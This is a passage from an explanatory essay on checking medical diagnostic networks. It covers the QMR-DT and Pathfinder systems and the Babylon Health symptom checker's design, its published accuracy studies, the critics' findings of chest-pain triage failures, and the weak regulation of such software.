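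For this kind of check, running many cases was more useful than reading the stored numbers, but the network had only 209 weights, and no physicians took part. The model also identified a group whose predicted risk was unusual given the patients' other characteristics. This does not prove an error, because some groups do have unusual risks, and only medical knowledge or better records can show which ones.

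A similar experiment with physicians would be practical. Researchers could delete an arrow, set a prior to zero or reverse a cause and effect in a network the size of QMR-DT. Physicians would review cases with or without explanations, including some where the fault changed the diagnosis and some where it did not. The researchers would count false alarms as well as faults found, since someone who distrusted every result would catch every fault. If explanations raised the share of faults found from 30% to 50%, about 90 independent assessments in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, compared with the 65 in each group that Suermondt and Cooper collected.

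### Can physicians explain themselves?

Physicians cannot fully explain their own diagnoses, so it may seem unfair to demand all this of a program. Even Nathwani could not say why some of his probabilities differed between the two versions of Pathfinder. Kuipers, Moskowitz and Kassirer (1988) had to ask three expert physicians to think aloud, and then cross-examine them, to study how they made one difficult decision. Henrion and Druzdzel cite that work as further evidence that people reason about uncertainty mainly in words, so a physician's account would not contain weights that add up either.

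A network can recalculate a diagnosis as if it had never received a finding, which a physician cannot reliably do. An explanation based on removing findings also uses the same numbers as the diagnosis, whereas a person may think of reasons after reaching a diagnosis.

A physician can answer questions that nobody anticipated. In the case where QMR-DT ranked the patient's thyroid cancer 57th, a colleague could have asked a specialist whether contraceptives explained the high hormone level. The specialist might well have said yes and reconsidered. QMR-DT had no link between contraceptives and the hormone level, so no explanation of its result could have included that possibility.

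A program's errors also spread further than a physician's. A physician who never considers primary aldosteronism in men will miss it only in their own patients, and a colleague may catch the mistake. QMR-DT, which gave the disease a prior probability of zero in men, would have missed it in every man, wherever the program ran. The objection is therefore a good reason not to insist on complete explanations, but someone still needs to find such errors.

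The physician who acts on the diagnosis is still responsible for it. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ Voice* worried about taking that responsibility even when they trusted the AI enough to use it.

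## Babylon Health: a diagnostic network offered to the public

Physicians who used QMR or Pathfinder could reject a result that didn't fit the patient. Babylon Health, a London company that Ali Parsa founded in 2013, offered its symptom checker directly to patients, who had much less to compare its answers with. A user typed in a complaint, answered a chatbot's questions, and received a list of possible causes and advice on where to seek care. The company said the checker had been used more than 1.7 million times by the end of 2019, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019).

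Hugh Harvey, a radiologist who worked at Babylon from 2016 to 2017, told Sifted that the first version of the chatbot ran on a spreadsheet of clinical pathways that junior doctors had written (*The rise — and fall — of Babylon*, 2023). Doctors were already complaining about the chatbot when Babylon began building a network in 2017, so the network can't have caused the earliest failures.

### Risk factors, diseases and symptoms

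*A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) described the network shortly before its release. Medical experts drew the arrows between risk factors, diseases and symptoms. The priors came from epidemiological data where available, and several experts independently supplied the other probabilities, such as how often a disease causes a symptom. The network covered most conditions that British general practitioners (GPs) see, but not skin conditions, pregnancy or childhood illnesses.

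Richens, Lee and Johri used a three-layer research version of the network in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020). It combined causes by the noisy-OR rule, as QMR-DT did, but placed risk factors above the diseases they make more likely. The arrow between smoking and heart attack therefore runs from smoking to heart attack, whereas in QMR-DT it ran the other way. The extra layer also makes two diseases that share a risk factor tend to occur together in the model.

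The system showed patients a condition only if it passed a threshold that depended on both its severity and the probability the network had calculated for it. A separate calculation chose among six kinds of advice, from self-care to calling an ambulance. It weighed the probability of each disease against the harm the disease could do under each choice, with a penalty for sending people to hospital unnecessarily. Fixed rules then overrode the calculation for certain combinations of "red-flag" symptoms, which need urgent treatment whatever their cause.

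The calculation also had to be fast, because patients were waiting for an answer. *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models* (Douglas, Zarov and colleagues, 2017) proposed a neural network that estimates every disease's probability in a single pass. Researchers had tried a similar approach, called a recognition network, on a copy of QMR-DT.

*Universal Marginalizer for Amortised Inference and Embedding of Generative Models* (2018) combines these estimates with random trials. The neural network suggests which diseases to try, and the program scores each trial with the diagnostic network's probabilities. As with likelihood weighting in QMR-DT, too few trials can give a wrong answer.

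Babylon also used neural networks to interpret what patients typed. A mistake at that stage would give the diagnostic network the wrong findings, just as a QMR user's choice of terms could.

### Which symptoms would disappear?

Richens and colleagues argued that the most probable disease is not always the best diagnosis. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common among elderly smokers, so this patient may well have it, but it is unlikely to be causing these symptoms. Angina, chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart, is a better explanation.

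They proposed ranking each disease by its "expected disablement", the number of the patient's symptoms that would probably disappear if someone removed that disease and changed nothing else. Suppose that of 10,000 elderly smokers, 3,000 have emphysema, which in this invented example never causes chest pain. Another 5% of all the smokers, independently of emphysema, have angina, which causes chest pain half the time. Other causes produce chest pain in 10% of everyone. The smokers with chest pain then fall into four groups:

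| Cause of the chest pain | Patients |
|---|---|
| Angina alone | 225 |
| Angina and another cause, either of which would have been enough | 25 |
| Another cause, in a patient who also has angina | 25 |
| Another cause, in a patient without angina | 950 |

Of these 1,225 patients, 30% have emphysema and 22% have angina, so a ranking by posterior probability puts emphysema first. But removing emphysema would relieve nobody's chest pain, while removing angina would relieve it in 225 patients. The expected disablement is therefore 0 for emphysema and 225/1,225, or 0.18, for angina, so this measure ranks angina first. If a patient has several symptoms, the program adds the figures for each symptom.

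A second measure, "expected sufficiency", counts the symptoms that would remain if every cause except the disease disappeared. For angina it is 250/1,225, or 0.20, because it includes the 25 patients with two sufficient causes.

An auditor with enough patient records could check the 30% and the 22% by counting. The 0.18 is harder to check, because all 275 patients in the first three groups have both angina and chest pain, and their records would look the same. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such measures generally require assumptions as well as data. The 0.18 depends on the assumption that the noisy-OR rule correctly describes how the causes act.

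The arithmetic itself is easier to verify. Their formula is exact and has the same alternating sum as Quickscore.

### 1,671 written cases and 44 doctors

To test the new ranking, a panel of doctors wrote 1,671 vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients whose disease the author had chosen. Another 44 doctors diagnosed at least 50 vignettes each, and 159 on average. They could list as many diseases as they liked, and the program then had to give a list of the same length for that case. A list counted as correct if it included the true disease:

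| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.4% |
| Network, ranked by posterior probability | 72.5% |
| Network, ranked by expected disablement | 77.2% |
| Network, ranked by expected sufficiency | 77.3% |

When it ranked diseases by expected sufficiency, the network did better than 32 of the doctors, tied with one and did worse than 11. (The paper's text gives 12 for the last figure, which would make 45 doctors.) The true disease ranked higher by expected sufficiency than by probability in 24.7% of the vignettes, and lower in 1.9%. Improvement was most common for very rare diseases, occurring in 32.9% of their vignettes.

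The improvement was small for the top-ranked diagnosis, about 2.5%. In lists of more than five diseases, missed diagnoses fell by about 30%.

Richens and colleagues got this improvement without changing any of the network's arrows or probabilities. Someone who had checked every stored number would still have to check the ranking rule to know which disease a patient would see first.

The test used vignettes instead of real patients, although the doctors also got written notes that the program could not use, which should have helped them. More importantly, the 77% accuracy was not measured on Babylon's live service. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the network tested was not the one Babylon was using for patients.

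### The claims of June 2018

At the Royal College of Physicians in June 2018, Parsa announced that Babylon's chatbot had passed the exam British doctors take to become GPs, scoring 81% compared with an average of 72% for doctors. Razzaki and colleagues had tested the program on sample questions from the exam's two parts. Its first three suggestions included the right condition for 13 of 15 questions from one part and 27 of 36 from the other. The percentages for the two parts average 81%, but the score across all 51 questions was 78%. The questions covered only diagnosis, and Razzaki and colleagues wrote that the result did not show the program could pass the whole exam.

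Their main experiment used 100 vignettes. GPs played the patients, and seven other doctors and the program questioned them. An independent judge set the range of acceptable advice for each case. One participant, Doctor B, did much worse at diagnosis than the others and also saw the most cases:

| | Babylon | All seven doctors | Without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that included the right condition | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
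| Listed conditions that were right | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| Advice that was urgent enough | 97.0% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| Advice within the judge's range | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.6% |

Enrico Coiera, a professor of health informatics, pointed out Doctor B's effect on the results in a review he posted that month (Coiera, 2018, *Paper Review*). Without Doctor B, the doctors did better than Babylon on every measure of diagnosis. The difference in the second row is tiny either way, so the figures mainly show that seven doctors were too few. Babylon still gave urgent enough advice more often, but nobody had tested whether any of the differences were statistically significant.

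Coiera also objected that some of the GPs playing patients worked for Babylon, and that every vignette described a condition the network covered. He compared this to testing a program on its own training data. That comparison goes too far, because Razzaki and colleagues kept the test vignettes separate from those they used to adjust the network.

*Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018), a letter to *The Lancet*, concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that Babylon's system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the system might do significantly worse.

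These criticisms were about the experiment and left open whether the network's probabilities were right. Coiera could not examine the probabilities and suggested that a better paper would include the diagnostic models so that others could validate them.

### Chest pain

David Watkins, a cancer specialist in Britain's National Health Service, started testing the chatbot in 2017. He posted dozens of screen recordings under the name Dr Murphy. In several, he entered the symptoms of an emergency, such as a heart attack, and the chatbot told him he could deal with it at home.

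*UK's MHRA says it has 'concerns' about Babylon Health* (Lomas, 2021) reports that in May 2018 Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), alerted Babylon that its chatbot had missed symptoms of a heart attack in one case and of a blood clot in a deep vein in another. Babylon had still not released the new network in June, so both failures probably came from the older pathways.

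The cause of a failure Watkins posted in September 2019 is harder to determine. He entered the same details for a man and a woman, both 59-year-old smokers with sudden chest pain and nausea. The chatbot suggested depression or a panic attack for the woman. For the man, it also suggested serious heart problems and advised going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance.

If the service worked as Razzaki and colleagues described, several parts of it could have produced this difference. Suppose the network gave the man a 6% probability of a heart attack and the woman 3%. Suppose also that staying at home with a heart attack does 1,000 units of harm and a trip to hospital does 40. The expected harm of staying at home is then 60 units for the man and 30 for the woman, so the program sends only the man to hospital.

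Watkins could see only the final answers, which fit several explanations. The 3% might be too low, which would be a fault in the network. It might also be correct, with the harm of a missed heart attack set too low. A red-flag rule for sudden chest pain with nausea would have sent both patients to hospital, so perhaps that rule was missing. The display threshold could also explain why heart problems vanished from the woman's list.

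Babylon's staff could narrow down the cause of a failure by running each vignette twice during development, once with only the findings that the chatbot's questions had brought out and once with every finding in the vignette. If the program succeeded only with the full list, the questions were at fault. If it failed both times, the staff could look at the network, the thresholds and the rules. An outsider could run only the first test.

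In February 2020, Watkins demonstrated another case on the BBC programme *Newsnight*, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11*. For an older male smoker with chest pain, the chatbot suggested gastritis or a sickle cell crisis, a complication of an inherited blood disease, and advised seeing a GP within six hours. A cardiologist on the programme confirmed that a heart attack was much more likely.

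This list is better evidence of the cause. People with sickle cell disease nearly always know they have it long before old age, so the network may have had a poor prior, or the chatbot may not have asked about the disease. The six-hour advice came from either the separate triage calculation or a gap in the rules.

Babylon responded by calling Watkins a troll. It said that only 100 of his 2,400 tests had raised concerns, and it accepted 20 as genuine errors. Because Watkins chose which cases to enter, his tests could show that dangerous failures existed, but the resulting figure of less than 1% is not the error rate for patients.

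Watkins told Lomas that Babylon corrected only the exact case he had posted, for patients of that age with those answers, and that similar failures kept appearing. He also described a cruder fix, sending everyone with chest pain to an emergency department. This rule protects people having a heart attack whatever the network calculates, but it also sends people with indigestion to hospital. If a wrong probability caused the original failure, the rule leaves it uncorrected, and it can still affect patients with other symptoms.

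### Registration without inspection

The MHRA wrote to Watkins in December 2020, "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share" (Lintern, 2021, *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*). The MHRA added that some of the issues fell outside its powers and that confidentiality prevented it from discussing any investigation. Babylon replied that the regulator had made no public statement about its safety and had imposed no penalty.

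Makers of such software had to register it with the MHRA but did not need its approval. According to Watkins, the MHRA had no legal duty to assess a registered device or to obtain documents on its development. The Financial Times' *High-profile health app under scrutiny after doctors’ complaints* notes that Babylon's service was in the same regulatory class as spectacles and sticking plasters. Stricter European rules would have changed this, but Britain left the European Union before they took effect. A company could therefore offer a diagnostic network to millions of people without any regulator having to check its probabilities.

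### Who could look inside

Saurabh Johri, Babylon's chief scientist, told Undark that the company's clinicians and engineers could "look under the hood" and follow the symptom checker's reasoning. Using a network gave this advantage only to people who worked at Babylon. Without access to the network's arrows and probabilities, Watkins and the other outside critics found failures by trying cases, and Coiera found weaknesses in the company's evidence by reading its paper.

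One complaint did concern the stored numbers. In an email to Watkins, an anonymous former employee wrote that most of the network's data came from the subjective input of local doctors and varied too much to be usable. MedCity News published part of the email in *Babylon Health’s CEO ‘Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes’* in 2023, after the company had failed.

Pathfinder's probabilities also came from one pathologist's judgement, so relying on doctors' judgement is not a fault in itself. Disagreement among the doctors would be more serious, but readers cannot check that claim because the published part of the email does not identify any particular entry. Watkins believed staff would have spoken openly in 2018 if they had not signed non-disclosure agreements.

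Even the research network was hard to examine at first. When Richens and colleagues published their test in August 2020, anyone who wanted the data had to apply to a Babylon committee, partly because the models were proprietary. The next month, they reported in a *Publisher Correction* (2020) that a revised data file left out "sensitive intellectual property". In March 2021, they announced in an *Author Correction* (2021) that the code and supporting data were now public. All three worked for Babylon, so they also corrected their statement that they had no competing interests.

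Researchers who wanted to check the complete vignettes still had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and work inside the company's network. Babylon's patients used a different model, so checking everything in the public files would not have audited the service.

Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 at a valuation of $4.2 billion. Former senior employees told Sifted that it had expanded into too many countries and products, and Parsa admitted in 2022 that it lost money on every patient in Britain. In August 2023 the company closed its American business and put much of its British business into administration, a form of insolvency. eMed bought the British operations the next month. By October, Babylon had raised less than $7 million from selling its businesses. Most of these problems were commercial, so the collapse is not evidence that the network's probabilities were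 wrong.
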